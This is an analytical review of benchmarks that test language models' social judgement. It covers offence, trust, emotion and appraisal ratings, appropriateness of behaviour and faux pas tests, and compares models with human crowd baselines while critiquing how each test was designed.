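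In a further experiment, a model was first trained on a whole category and then on single tasks. The average score for offensiveness stayed at 0.76. The average for trustworthiness fell from 0.66 to 0.64, and to 0.62 when the first stage included all of SocKET. Both drops were statistically significant. The ten trust tasks therefore seem to need several largely unrelated skills, so their average probably doesn't measure any single ability.

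### Scenarios written for the test

Three benchmarks from 2026 use scenarios instead of collections of labelled messages. SoMBench, which *ZenGen* (2026) introduced alongside a method for training models in social reasoning, comes closest to covering all three judgements. Its 3,481 items are based on 284 scenarios and cover 71 types of task in 17 categories, including emotion, the internalisation of norms, and trust and deception. Each test case has four questions about the same story: one with a single correct option, one with several, one about whether a claim is justified, and one that requires a written answer. Of the 20 models tested, Claude Opus 4.8 scored highest (72.1%), followed by GPT-5.4 (69.4%) and GPT-5.5 (69.1%). The small Qwen3-8B scored lowest (42.7%).

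*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tests social awareness alongside a model's knowledge of its own thinking, of itself and of its situation. The social part has 673 multiple-choice questions, adapted from earlier datasets, about what characters believe, what a speaker implies, whether behaviour is acceptable in a named country, and what a social cue reveals. The questions about acceptable behaviour are close to offence judgements, and some of the cue questions are about feelings, but none of the four groups is about trust. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored highest of the 18 models, with 61.5%, where guessing would give about 29%. The newest models tested date from 2025.

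These scores look low for models that do well on older tests, partly because the researchers favoured questions that models got wrong. Li and colleagues removed every social question that three older models all answered correctly. The SoMBench researchers went further by generating 15 to 20 versions of each original case, each with a rewritten story. They tried these on several models and kept four per case, favouring versions in which the models got the targeted question wrong and the other questions right. They also rewrote questions and favoured those that produced the most errors. Just over half of the final items are rewritten or harder versions.

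Selecting difficult situations makes sense if the aim is to tell strong models apart, since a test that every model passes can't do that. But it means that Claude Opus 4.8's 72% understates how often the model understands ordinary social situations.

Another reason for caution about the more detailed SoMBench results is that the reported averages are inconsistent. *ZenGen* gives an average of 94% on questions with one correct option and 56% on questions with several, which would suggest that models find one plausible reading of a situation and miss the others. However, the averages for the four formats imply that the typical model scored about 69% overall, while those for long and short stories imply about 59%.

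### Comparisons with people

The SoMBench chapter of *ZenGen* gives no human score. Fifteen students with a background in psychology checked the items, answering the questions before seeing the official answers. Their answers could have supplied at least a rough human baseline.

Li and colleagues recruited 12 high-school students, 12 doctoral students and 12 engineers to answer 40 of the social questions. They report that the median model beat the best of these groups on social awareness by 26.9%. The median model scored 60 on the 40 questions, so if the percentage is relative, the best group scored about 47. But they also report that the median model beat people on only one of the benchmark's functions, recognising whether a text comes from a test or from real use. It is hard to see how both statements could be true.

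Even a correct score of 47 would be hard to interpret, because responses are scored against an official answer rather than a crowd's consensus. Some questions are hard for people because they involve keeping track of a lot, such as where Sophia thinks Benjamin thinks William thinks the turnip is. Others have no obvious right answer, so a person who disagrees with the official one may not have misunderstood anything. In one, somebody tears off Kendall's shirt while Kendall is crowd surfing at a concert, and the reader must describe Kendall as someone who likes to party, as embarrassed, or as regretting the loss of the shirt. Li and colleagues removed questions they considered ambiguous, but later removing those that three models all solved may have raised the share of doubtful ones.

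*APRil* (Lan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has models write their answers instead of choosing between fixed options. Its benchmark contains 2,196 scenarios in Chinese. GPT-5.5 expanded them from 560 handwritten outlines, and human reviewers then revised them. In one, a former roommate writes late at night to ask whether it is worth quitting a job at 30 to study in Britain, then insists that he is only asking about a friend. A model first analyses the situation, then writes a reply to the roommate as a separate task.

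Every scenario has its own rubric, a list of points that a good answer makes and of errors that cost marks. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, acts as the judge and checks the answer against the list. The score is

100 × (points made − errors) / points available,

with a minimum of zero. Lan and colleagues add up the points over all scenarios before dividing. For the analyses, they do this separately for social cues, mental states and the structure of the conflict, and average the three results.

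Among 12 models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro wrote the best analyses (83.6) and Gemini 3.8 Flash the best replies (42.9). Models were weakest on mental states, averaging 57, compared with about 74 on each of the other two parts. A good analysis did not guarantee a good reply. For example, GPT-5.1 scored 100 for working out that the "friend" was probably the roommate himself, but 0 for its reply, which teased him about it.

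Four Chinese adults with university degrees also completed both tasks for 110 of the scenarios. They averaged 48.5 on analysis, against 88.6 for the best model on the same scenarios, and 44.2 on replies, where only Gemini 3.8 Flash (51.1) and Kimi K2.5 in its reasoning mode (44.9) did better. People may have scored below most models on analysis because they do not write down everything they notice, rather than because they understand social situations less well. Lan and colleagues partly endorse this explanation. The rubric for an analysis has about 13 points on average, and a long, methodical answer covers more of them. The researchers also consulted models' trial answers when they refined the rubrics, which may have favoured points that models tend to mention.

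The size of the gap also depends on the judge. When three people graded a sample of the models' answers, GPT-5.6 Luna's scores for the analyses differed from theirs by less than 5 points on average. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which the researchers tried as an alternative judge, ranked the analyses in an order slightly closer to the human ranking, but its scores differed from the human scores by about 30 points.

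## Judging what people feel

In the simplest sentiment task, a rater sees one word or picture and gives it a number, usually for valence (how pleasant or unpleasant it is) or arousal (how calming or exciting it is). Psychologists have collected such ratings from large crowds for decades, so researchers can give models the same tasks.

In *Large Language Models are Highly Aligned with Human Ratings of Emotional Stimuli*, Ogg, Ashcraft and colleagues (2025) compared five models' ratings of one set of words and two sets of pictures with crowd ratings. In a typical prompt, they asked the models to rate the word "respectful" for happiness, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (extremely). They ran each model twenty times per task, as if it were twenty participants, and averaged its ratings of each item. GPT-4o's ratings were generally the closest to the crowd's. On the words, they correlated with the crowd's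 at 0.90 for valence and at 0.89 to 0.93 for happiness, anger, sadness, fear and disgust.

The models' ratings agreed least with people's on arousal, with correlations from 0.59 to 0.81 across all models and datasets. GPT-4o's correlation was 0.79 for the same words. Agreement was highest on happiness, at 0.86 to 0.91. Ogg and colleagues conclude that models align better with people on the five emotions than on the two dimensions of valence and arousal. But the best model, GPT-4o, reached 0.90 for valence, which is within its range for the five emotions, so the difference for that model is due to arousal.

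The researchers did not score individual people against the rest of the crowd, so these correlations lack a crowd baseline. Trott found that GPT-4's positive–negative ratings of words were about as good as those of eleven people combined, which suggests that one person would do worse than the models. Memorisation is harder to rule out, since the human ratings appeared between 1999 and 2017, long before these models were trained.

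### Why arousal is harder

Disagreement among people does not explain why models do worse on arousal. *Visual Affect Analysis* (2026) tested this with pictures, using the correlation between the average ratings of two random halves of the raters as the noise ceiling. More disagreement lowers this ceiling, which for arousal was 0.69 in one collection and 0.85 in another. Gemini 3 Flash, the best model, reached at least 98% of the ceiling for valence, joy, sadness and disgust, but only 56% to 68% for arousal.

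These percentages understate the gap because they use the correlation between two half-crowds as the ceiling, and the true ceiling is higher. A correlation of 0.69 between the halves gives a reliability of 0.82 for the whole crowd by the Spearman–Brown formula, and the ceiling is the square root of that, about 0.90. Using the higher ceiling would lower all the percentages, with the largest drop for arousal.

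*Valence-Arousal Subspace in LLMs* (2026) attributes the difficulty with arousal to missing context. The researchers estimated ratings from a model's internal representations of 44,728 words instead of asking the model for them. The estimates correlated with human ratings at 0.71 for valence and 0.23 for arousal. Their explanation is that a word's pleasantness is part of its meaning, while how exciting it is depends on the situation. That may be true, but the people who rated the words had no context either. Missing context could make their ratings noisy, but it doesn't explain why the model's estimates correlate so weakly with their average.

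Models do not always do worst on arousal. In *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), they matched a British set of word ratings about as well on arousal as on valence. They did worse on dominance (how much in control a word makes people feel) and on how masculine or feminine a word seems.

### Appraisal

Events are harder to judge than words because the same event can please one person and upset another. According to appraisal theory, this happens because emotions depend on how people interpret an event in light of their own goals and beliefs. Psychologists break this interpretation, called an appraisal, into dimensions such as whether the event helps or hinders a goal, who was responsible for it, how much control the person had, and whether it was fair.

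*Evaluating Subjective Cognitive Appraisals of Emotions from Large Language Models* (2023) describes the theory that people may appraise the same situation differently, but those who appraise it the same way are more likely to feel the same emotion. If Mara thinks her talk went badly because she didn't rehearse, for example, Tom's use of "brave" may make her ashamed. If she blames a colleague who changed her slides that morning, she may be angry. If she only wanted to get to the end without fainting, she may be proud. The onlookers, who have no stake in the talk, may just be embarrassed.

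People also reason from an emotion back to its possible causes. *Beyond Context to Cognitive Appraisal* (2025) contrasts this backward reasoning, as when someone sees John crying and works out what might have happened, with forward reasoning from a situation to an emotion. Both differ from recognising an emotion in a text that more or less names it.

### Amy's college applications

Gandhi and colleagues tested inference in both directions. They began with a causal template, a diagram in which an outcome and a person's appraisals of it produce an emotion, which may show on the person's face. Ten of their 20 background stories varied whether the outcome fitted the person's goal and whether the person felt in control of it, and the other ten varied whether the outcome seemed safe and whether the person expected it. A language model then filled in the details.

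In one story, Amy is applying to college. The language model wrote two options each for her goal, her belief about control and the outcome. She wants to attend either the local state college or a private liberal arts college, she believes either that she can influence the decision or that admissions are mostly random, and either the first college accepts her and the second rejects her, or the reverse. These combine into 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 versions. In each version, the researchers could leave out the emotion, the outcome, the goal or the belief about control and ask about the missing part, which makes 32 questions. Asking each question with and without a picture of a facial expression makes 64, so 20 stories give 1,280.

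Suppose Amy wants to attend the state college but gets into only the private one. If she believes she can influence the decision, the template labels her emotion "frustrated". If she believes admissions are random, the label is "disappointed". Had the state college accepted her, the labels would be "joyful" and "grateful" respectively. In a backward question, the reader might learn that the state college accepted Amy, that she thought she had some influence, and that she is joyful, and then have to infer which college she wanted.

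About 20 of the 567 participants answered each question. The researchers scored each participant against the most common answer among the others (leave-one-out), and each model against the participants' most common answer. Guessing would be right 25% of the time on emotion questions, which had four options, and 50% of the time on all other questions, which had two. The table gives scores for the first set of models on questions without faces. For some of the model scores, the models were prompted to write out their reasoning.

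| What was missing from the story | Typical person | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Emotion (safety stories) | 69% | Claude 3 Opus 79%, GPT-4 Turbo 71%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 60% |
| Outcome (safety stories) | 76% | GPT-4 Turbo 90%, Claude 3 Opus 89% |
| Outcome (goal stories) | 92% | GPT-4 Turbo 81%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 58% |
| The person's goal | 86% | GPT-4 Turbo 89% |
| Whether the person felt in control | 73% | Claude 3 Opus 81% |
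| Whether the outcome seemed safe | 70% | Claude 3 Opus 61% |

A later version of the study replaced Claude 3 Opus with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which did better on control (87%) but no better on safety (61%). Adding faces raised agreement on emotions by 8.9 percentage points, but lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score on outcomes in the goal stories from 87% to 73%.

Asking models to reason step by step before answering raised their agreement with people by 6.9 points on average. The gain was largest where the answer follows from a short chain of logic, as in questions about goals. For example, if Amy is joyful and the state college accepted her, that was the college she wanted, and a model that writes this out is less likely to get the answer wrong. On these questions, GPT-4's agreement rose from 71% to 89% and Gemini's from 74% to 80%.

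The template's own labels for emotions in the safety stories agreed with the participants' choices only 41% of the time. In one story, a hiker named Sarah expects pleasant weather but finds snow at the summit. If she thinks snow is dangerous, the template labels her "devastated", which seems too strong for a reaction to bad weather. Gandhi and colleagues conclude that researchers should use human judgements rather than theory as the standard for emotions.

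### The "superhuman" result

The 2024 version of the study described models as "superhuman" in some conditions, chiefly because Claude 3 Opus scored 79% on emotions in the safety stories while people scored 69%. The score measures how often an answer matches the crowd's most common one, so anyone who reliably picks the popular answer will beat people who give their own. A higher score therefore does not show an insight into feelings that people lack.

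The lead is also small when converted into a number of people. If each person had a 69% chance of giving the most common answer to each question, and was equally likely to choose any of the other three options otherwise, a vote among three people would find the most common answer about 82% of the time, with ties broken at random. Real questions vary in difficulty, so this figure is rough, but it makes Claude 3 Opus about as good as two or three people voting together. A perfect predictor of the crowd would score close to 100%.

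Some of the participants' errors were probably lapses of attention. Working out Amy's goal from her joy takes almost no insight, yet participants agreed with one another on such questions only 86% of the time. Claude 3 Opus also scored nine points higher than people on emotions but nine points lower on whether an outcome had seemed safe. The later version describes the results more fairly when it says that models match and sometimes exceed the agreement between participants.

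### What breaks when models rate the appraisals

A model can pick the right emotion from four options without appraising events as people do. In *Large language models show fragile cognitive reasoning about human emotions*, Bhattacharyya, Kuriabov and colleagues (2025) tested how six models, including o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek R1, appraise events. They used 274 everyday scenarios about 15 emotions. GPT-4o wrote most of the scenarios, and people checked all of them. For each scenario, the models answered 17 questions on numerical scales, such as how pleasant the situation was. They were asked for their own appraisals, not for predictions of what people would say.

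The researchers then looked at which ratings rise and fall together and compared the pattern with an influential older study of people. Responsibility, control and obstacles were important in both, but fairness and effort differed. In people, fairness is closely tied to pleasantness, but in most of the models it explained little of the variation and was tied to certainty or attention instead. Effort is a separate and fairly minor dimension for people, but in most models' ratings it was nearly the same as obstacles and unpleasantness.

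The models' accounts of their own judgements were unreliable too. When asked which single dimension best distinguished a scenario, the models mostly chose responsibility or control and almost never effort, although effort accounted for much of the variation in their ratings.

Closely related emotions were also hard to tell apart. Bhattacharyya and colleagues tried to identify the emotion behind each scenario from a model's 17 ratings. Happiness and sadness were easy to distinguish from each other, but frustration, disgust, sadness and shame were hard to pick out from the full list of 15 emotions. For disgust, the small Llama 3 model's ratings gave an F1 score of only 0.16. Results were much better and steadier when the researchers merged the 15 emotions into four groups by valence and arousal. They acknowledge that 17 ratings may be too few to separate 15 emotions, so the method may explain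 part of the failure.

Finally, the researchers gave the models personas. Personality traits made a difference; a neurotic persona, for instance, raised the ratings of effort. The researchers detected no effect of nationality (American, Mexican, Nigerian, Danish or Japanese), although studies of people do find cultural differences in appraisal. However, they had deliberately avoided scenarios that concern only one group, which may have made any effect of culture smaller.

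The comparison with people is looser here than in Gandhi and colleagues' study. The people in the older study drew on situations from their own lives, while the models rated scenarios that were mostly machine-written, so some of the differences between people and models may come from the material. The two studies are also compatible, because a model can correctly predict that Amy will be disappointed and still rate the effort or fairness of her situation in a way that no crowd would.

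### Emotional intelligence tests

Models have their largest lead over people on emotional intelligence tests, which psychologists use to measure how well someone understands and handles emotions. In *Large language models are proficient in solving and creating emotional intelligence tests*, Schlegel, Sommer and Mortillaro (2025) gave five such tests to six models, including ChatGPT-4, Claude 3.5 Haiku and DeepSeek V3. Each model took each test ten times in separate conversations. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for the people in the studies that originally validated the tests.

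Two of the tests are about what someone feels. In one item, an unpleasant supervisor leaves Alfonso's workplace, and the options are joy, hope, regret, relief and sadness. The other three tests are about what to think or do, for example when a colleague who has just lost his job starts crying ten minutes before your meeting.

The right answers to these tests come from theory, research or experts rather than from a crowd. The answers to Alfonso's test come from appraisal theory, which assigns each emotion its own pattern of appraisals. The other test of understanding uses longer stories in which a character has two emotions, and its answers come from theory and from research on the cues that accompany each emotion. Experts chose the answers for one of the three tests about handling emotions, and the answers to the other two follow theories of emotion regulation and of conflict management.

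A score of 81% therefore shows that models give the answers psychologists consider correct, though most people may not share those answers. Gandhi and colleagues' labels also came from appraisal theory, and in the safety stories they often differed from people's choices. When the answer key comes from theory, a person can lose marks for giving the most common answer. The human average of 56% is also not a crowd baseline in the sense used here, because nobody scored those people against one another. Many of them were undergraduates, and they took the tests years earlier.

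The full items of at least three of the tests are available online, so the models may have seen them in training. Schlegel and colleagues partly addressed this concern in their second experiment. They told ChatGPT-4 the correct answers to the items it had missed, then had it write new versions of all five tests. They gave 467 people an original test and its new version. The original and new tests were equally difficult on average, and differences in clarity, realism and other qualities were small. People's scores on the two versions correlated at 0.46, so the versions overlap but do not rank people in the same order. Writing a usable test takes more than remembering answers, although ChatGPT-4 had the originals to imitate.

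### Asking the person who had the feeling

Amy and Alfonso are fictional, so judgements about their feelings can't be checked against their own accounts. *CAREBench* (Sun, Gross and colleagues, 2026) used real experiences instead. It asked 1,000 people in Britain and the United States to describe a recent emotional event, and a chatbot assembled each story from the person's own words. The storytellers then explained how they had interpreted the event, rated 22 appraisals, and chose the emotions they had felt. For 500 of the stories, five strangers read the story and answered the same questions about the storyteller. Sun and colleagues scored both the strangers and the models against the storyteller's own report.

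| | Human observers | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error in appraisal ratings | 0.389 | 0.357 | 0.365 |
| Error in strength of positive emotion | 0.259 | 0.213 | 0.210 |
| Error in strength of negative emotion | 0.324 | 0.237 | 0.251 |
| F1 for naming positive emotions | 0.615 | 0.490 | 0.556 |
| F1 for naming negative emotions | 0.564 | 0.639 | 0.630 |

Lower values are better in the first three rows, and higher values are better in the last two. Both models were better than the average observer at judging the strength of feelings and naming negative emotions. They were worse at naming positive emotions, and most often missed hope, gratitude and inspiration.

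The weakness on positive emotions depends partly on how F1 is calculated. The F1 scores in the table are averages over stories. When Sun and colleagues instead pooled the labels from all stories before calculating F1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored slightly higher than the observers on positive emotions (0.535 against 0.525), and GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower (0.517).

They also conclude that models are worse than people at explaining how the storyteller saw the event, but the evidence for this is weak. Models scored lower than observers on most measures of word overlap with the storyteller's explanation, but word overlap is a crude test of understanding. Human judges who compared explanations of 100 stories found Claude's consistent with the storyteller's more often than they did the observers' (0.57 against 0.45), and chose Claude's and the observers' as the best response about equally often.

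Gandhi and colleagues found that written-out reasoning helped, but Sun and colleagues found the opposite. When they gave models their own explanations of a storyteller's appraisals before asking for the emotions, the F1 score for negative emotions fell by 0.055 for Claude and 0.103 for GPT-5.2. The explanations tended to be exaggerated, which may have led the models to see stronger or additional feelings. The tasks also differ, because Amy's story states her goal and beliefs, so the model only has to combine them. With a real story, the model has to guess what the storyteller wanted and believed, and a wrong guess carries over into its judgement of the emotions.

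### Where models still fall short

Models now come close to the crowd's consensus, and often beat a typical person, at judging the valence of a word, picture or experience and at identifying broad emotions such as joy and sadness. They are less reliable at judging arousal, distinguishing similar emotions and recognising feelings that people don't show.

*Emotional intelligence in large language models is fragmented* (Lv, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models from 2025 on apparent and hidden emotions, using expert-written items in Chinese and English. Every model did worse on hidden emotions. GPT-5 scored 67% on apparent emotions and 58% on hidden ones in Chinese, and 60% and 32% in English. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the highest English score on hidden emotions, at 38%.

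In one item, a senior employee dismisses a junior colleague's proposal as "immature" and offers no specific advice. The junior replies, "So do you have any specific suggestions?" Most models labelled the feeling as "grievance", while the official answer was "aversion/dissatisfaction". Lv and colleagues see a pattern of models mistaking restrained resistance for passive hurt. The difference matters because a hurt colleague needs reassurance, while a defiant one needs an argument. But the English labels barely convey it, and people might well disagree about which one fits. Without a human score on the same items, it's unclear how much of the English result is due to the models and how much to the wording.

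*PerSo* (2026) tests both models and people on situations where one person tries to persuade another. Emotion was the hardest for every model to infer, with scores from 20.5% to 59%, while most models scored between 60% and 80.5% on intentions. Annotators also agreed least about emotion. Claude Sonnet 4.6, the strongest model, scored below the best human participant by six points on emotion, two on beliefs and 4.5 on intentions, though the best participant is a much tougher standard than the typical person.

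## Judging what is inappropriate or hurtful in a situation

Whether behaviour is appropriate depends on where it happens. Shouting, for example, is normal at a football game but alarming in a lift. To test whether language models can make such judgements, Strimling and colleagues combined 37 everyday behaviours with 15 situations, producing 555 scenarios. The behaviours include belching, crying, flirting, praying aloud and working on a laptop, and the situations include a bar, a church, a job interview and one's own room. The method comes from a 1974 psychology study.

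For the human ratings, the researchers recruited 555 Americans in January 2023, balanced by gender, age, politics and education. Each person rated ten behaviours in each of five situations, from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate). The researchers report about 40 ratings per scenario, although 555 people giving 50 ratings each would produce 50 per scenario.

GPT-4.5 was tested in May 2025 and three other models that August. The models were asked for the average American rating and told that "writing on a bus" means writing while riding the bus, not on its surface.

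| | Mean absolute error | People outperformed | People outperformed with rounded answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 0.68 | 100% | 99.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| GPT-5 | 0.81 | 99.1% | 97.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.87 | 98.0% | 96.0% |

Claude Sonnet 4's answers clustered around seven values, none of which fell between 4.25 and 6.75. It therefore seldom predicted the mid-scale ratings that scenarios receive when the crowd's judgements are moderate or divided.

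The percentages are less impressive when converted into a number of people. The median standard error, the typical chance error in a scenario's average rating, was 0.32. With 40 ratings per scenario, this implies that individual ratings have a standard deviation of about 0.32 × √40, or 2 points, so one person's rating is typically about 1.6 points from the average. By the formula given earlier, GPT-4.5 is then equivalent to between five and six people, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 to about four, and Claude Sonnet 4 to between three and four.

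This calculation is rough. Allowing for chance error in the crowd's average would add about one person at most. A bigger problem is that people agree much more about some scenarios than others, with standard errors from 0.04 to 0.53. At the low end, a random person is only about 0.2 points from the average, so a model with an error of 0.7 would do worse than almost anybody. At the high end, a model with the same error would be about as accurate as the average of fifteen people's ratings.

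### Reading in church and mumbling at the movies

Strimling and colleagues listed the ten scenarios on which GPT-4.5 was furthest from the crowd and checked how the other models did on them. The table gives six of the ten.

| | Crowd | GPT-4.5 | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reading in church | 6.43 | 2.73 | 8.05 | 2.35 | 4.92 |
| Reading in class | 7.89 | 5.29 | 7.70 | 2.15 | 3.03 |
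| Mumbling at the movies | 4.00 | 1.27 | 1.92 | 1.25 | 1.04 |
| Kissing at the movies | 4.57 | 7.41 | 7.53 | 6.75 | 6.11 |
| Drinking water at a job interview | 5.39 | 7.85 | 8.28 | 6.85 | 7.35 |
| Waving to a friend in one's own room | 7.72 | 3.02 | 8.85 | 7.85 | 8.42 |

Strimling and colleagues suggest that some social knowledge comes from experience rather than text. People who have attended a church service know that reading there means hymns and prayers, whereas a model may associate reading with novels. They argue that mumbling, though it generally sounds bad, is the most considerate way to talk at the movies. They suspect that training data gives a biased picture of kissing in cinemas, because films and books often include such romantic scenes but seldom mention others in the audience. They acknowledge that all these explanations are speculative.

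The wording of the scenarios explains the errors about reading at least as well. "Reading in church" doesn't specify what the person is reading, and the right answer depends almost entirely on that. GPT-5 rated reading in church higher than the crowd did, and came within 0.2 points of the crowd on reading in class. It has no more experience of churches and classrooms than GPT-4.5 has, so the information it needed for a favourable interpretation, for example that the person is reading a hymn book, was available in text.

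Mumbling is better evidence for Strimling and colleagues, because all four models made the same mistake. But the wording may explain this mistake too. Mumbling means speaking indistinctly, but people who gave it high ratings may have been thinking of whispering to a friend. The crowd's average rating of 4.00 is also below the middle of the scale, so on average people did not approve of mumbling.

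Drinking water at a job interview is hard to misread, yet all four models rated its appropriateness too high. Advice for job applicants may be more relaxed about a glass of water than the average American is. If so, the error comes from a skew in what people write down, as with kissing, and training on more representative text could correct it. Researchers could test whether ambiguous descriptions or skewed text caused the errors by specifying the details, for example "reading from the hymn book in church" or "whispering to a friend at the movies", and seeing which errors disappear. Strimling and colleagues did not do this.

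In seven of GPT-4.5's ten largest errors, the crowd's average was also between 4.0 and 5.4, while the model predicted a clear verdict one way or the other. An average in the middle can mean that most people were lukewarm or that some gave an 8 and others a 1, and the published averages don't show which. If the crowd was divided, the model may have identified the more common view but underestimated how many people disagreed with it.

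### Errors that models share

On these ten scenarios, the other three models erred in the same direction as GPT-4.5 in 24 of 30 cases. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlation between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 (GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4) to 0.60 (GPT-4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro).

The models' errors would correlate somewhat even if the models had nothing in common, because Strimling and colleagues compared them all with the same human averages. If the 40 people who rated a scenario were unusually strict, every model would seem too lenient on it. The correlation this produces equals the variance of the shared noise divided by the variance of a model's errors. The shared noise has a variance of about 0.32², or 0.10. If the errors follow a bell curve, a mean absolute error of 0.68 to 0.87 implies a variance of about 0.7 to 1.2. Shared noise would therefore produce a correlation of only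 about 0.1, so it doesn't explain most of the correlation between the models' errors.

The six correlations between the models' errors average 0.49, which limits what anyone can gain by consulting several models. If all four models had an error of 0.78, their average, combining their predictions would reduce it to about 0.61, compared with 0.39 if their errors were independent. Four models from three companies are thus a much less varied panel than four people. The correlations don't show why the models go wrong, since they could share a literal reading of "mumble" just as easily as a lack of experience.

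### People's own views against predicted averages

The models predicted an average, while people gave their own ratings, so the comparison still has the weakness noted earlier. Strimling and colleagues reply that such ratings mostly report a shared norm. This is plausible, but it is unclear how much the ratings also reflect personal taste.

Suppose that asking people to predict the average rating would remove the variation in their ratings that comes from taste. Taste would have to account for about 70% of the variance for the typical person's error to fall from 1.6 to 0.87, level with Claude Sonnet 4, and about 82% for it to match GPT-4.5. These are large shares for questions about spitting and shouting in public, so the models would probably still beat the typical person on equal terms. However, they would outperform a smaller percentage of people, and the number of people each model is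 worth would fall.

People might also make new mistakes when predicting. Strimling and colleagues cite research on pluralistic ignorance, in which most members of a group misjudge what the others think, as evidence that people routinely estimate one another's attitudes, but the same research shows that these estimates can be badly wrong. The researchers propose giving people and models the same prediction task, which would settle the matter.

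### The faux pas test

The appropriateness ratings are about behaviour that anyone present can see, but whether a remark is hurtful can depend on facts the speaker doesn't know. *How Well Do Large Language Models Perform on Faux Pas Tests?* (Shapira, Zwirn and Goldberg, 2023) gives the example of a guest who tells his hosts that he likes all cakes except apple pie, unaware that they have baked him one. The same remark would be harmless if they had baked a cheesecake.

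Psychologists published a faux pas test for adults with damage to the frontal lobes in 1998 and a version for children a year later. The children's version has ten stories with a faux pas and ten control stories without one. After each story, the child answers four questions: whether anyone said something they shouldn't have, what it was, what happened in the plot, and whether the speaker knew or remembered the crucial fact. The child earns a point for a story only if all four answers are right. Children aged 9 to 11 average 8.2 out of 10 on the faux pas stories.

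Shapira and colleagues gave the children's version to 14 models. The best scores were 4 out of 10, by two versions of Flan-T5, a family of small open models from Google. ChatGPT and GPT-3 each scored 3. ChatGPT answered the first question correctly for six stories, the second for seven, the third for all ten and the fourth for seven. If its errors on the four questions were unrelated, it would get all four right on 0.6 × 0.7 × 1.0 × 0.7, or 29%, of the stories, and it actually did so on 30%. Someone who understands a faux pas tends to answer all four questions about it correctly, so ChatGPT's result looks more like four separate guesses, though ten stories are too few to be sure.

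Every model except ChatGPT scored zero on the control stories. When asked what the character should not have said, these models picked an innocent sentence or invented one, and some did so even after correctly answering that nobody had said anything wrong. ChatGPT scored 9 out of 10, but the researchers later found that it did better because it could see its earlier answers, which kept it consistent.

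They also had a clinical psychologist and a language researcher assess the models' longer answers for the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit a machine with understanding because it replies fluently, named after a 1960s chatbot. ChatGPT's answers to all 20 stories were coherent and persuasive but equivocal. Some contained both the right answer and a wrong one, so a generous reader could find the answer they expected.

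When the researchers asked for new faux pas stories, ChatGPT wrote eight that qualified, but each explicitly stated that the speaker didn't realise something, which readers are supposed to infer. None of GPT-3's stories qualified. In one, Emily is embarrassed at the mall because she has forgotten that her parents are rich.

### Did GPT-4 fail to understand, or decline to commit?

In 2023, Strachan and colleagues gave the test to 51 people and ran it fifteen times each on GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and the largest Llama 2 model. They scored only the question about what the speaker knew, for which the right answer is always no. GPT-4 did clearly worse than people, and GPT-3.5 got nearly everything wrong. Llama 2, the weakest model on the other tests in the study, did better than people, with a perfect score in all but one run. The pattern was similar on new stories the researchers wrote, so memorisation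 does not explain it.

Only two of the GPT models' 349 answers stated that the speaker did know. Their usual mistake was a noncommittal reply like the one GPT-4 gave about Lisa and the curtains. The researchers considered three possible reasons for this. The models might be unable to infer what the speaker knew. They might produce the right explanation alongside others but be unable to rank them. Or they might recognise the most likely explanation but decline to commit to it.

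GPT-4's perfect score when asked whether the speaker more likely knew or didn't know favours the third explanation. But a model that always answered "didn't know" would also have scored perfectly, since every story contained a faux pas. The researchers therefore wrote three versions of each of six new stories. In one version, the remark implied that the speaker didn't know the crucial fact, in another it implied that he did, and in the third it was neutral. A model that follows the story should change its answer from one version to the next.

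GPT-4 and the 900 human participants distinguished between the versions of the stories. Compared with the neutral version, GPT-4 was more likely to answer that the speaker "didn't know" after a faux pas and "knew" where the remark implied knowledge. Llama 2 gave much the same answers to the neutral version as to the one that implied knowledge, and it reported an offensive remark in every story. GPT-4 reported one in 15% of the neutral stories and 28% of those that implied knowledge, close to the human figures of 19% and 30%. Llama 2 therefore outscored people on the faux pas test only because every story in that test contained a faux pas.

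The results are good evidence that GPT-4 could draw the inference, but it was much more hesitant than people, even when asked only what was likely. On the neutral stories, it was unsure in 42 of 90 answers, compared with 28 of 303 for people. On the stories where the remark implied knowledge, it was unsure in 17 of 90 answers, while no person was unsure. Strachan and colleagues could not test whether OpenAI's training caused this caution, because they had no access to a version of GPT-4 without that training. Whether the caution is a mistake is also debatable, because the story about the curtains never states what Lisa knew, and "unclear" is wrong only by the standard of what people normally assume.

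### Later tests of faux pas

If GPT-4 was only reluctant to commit to an answer, telling it to commit should improve its score. In November 2023, Holl-Etten and colleagues told it to give the single most likely answer and to imagine itself in the characters' place. It scored 92% on the adult test in both English and German, close to the 95% that an earlier study found for adults without autistic traits. GPT-3.5 scored 84% in English and 80% in German. This supports the idea that GPT-4 could already understand a faux pas, but the researchers also scored six questions instead of one and recorded hedges such as "maybe" separately instead of marking them wrong. GPT-4 hedged in 42% of its German answers.

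The same researchers also used the Social Stories Questionnaire, which is closer to a plain offence judgement. The reader has to find the line in a conversation that could upset somebody. In one story, Kate greets a friend she hasn't seen for five years by remarking on "a few more lines on that face than I remember". GPT-4 found 63% of the upsetting lines in English and 67% in German, while GPT-3.5 found at most 28%. In an earlier study, women found 70% and men 60%. The score does not fall if a reader also marks one of the ten harmless passages as upsetting, so an oversensitive reader can still score well.

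The instruction to pick one answer may have helped GPT-4 more than the instructions to take a character's perspective. *UniToMBench* (2025) tested a perspective-taking prompting method, and recognition of faux pas got worse. Without the method, five models scored between 33% and 74% on multiple-choice questions about faux pas. However, the models and format were different from those in the GPT-4 test.

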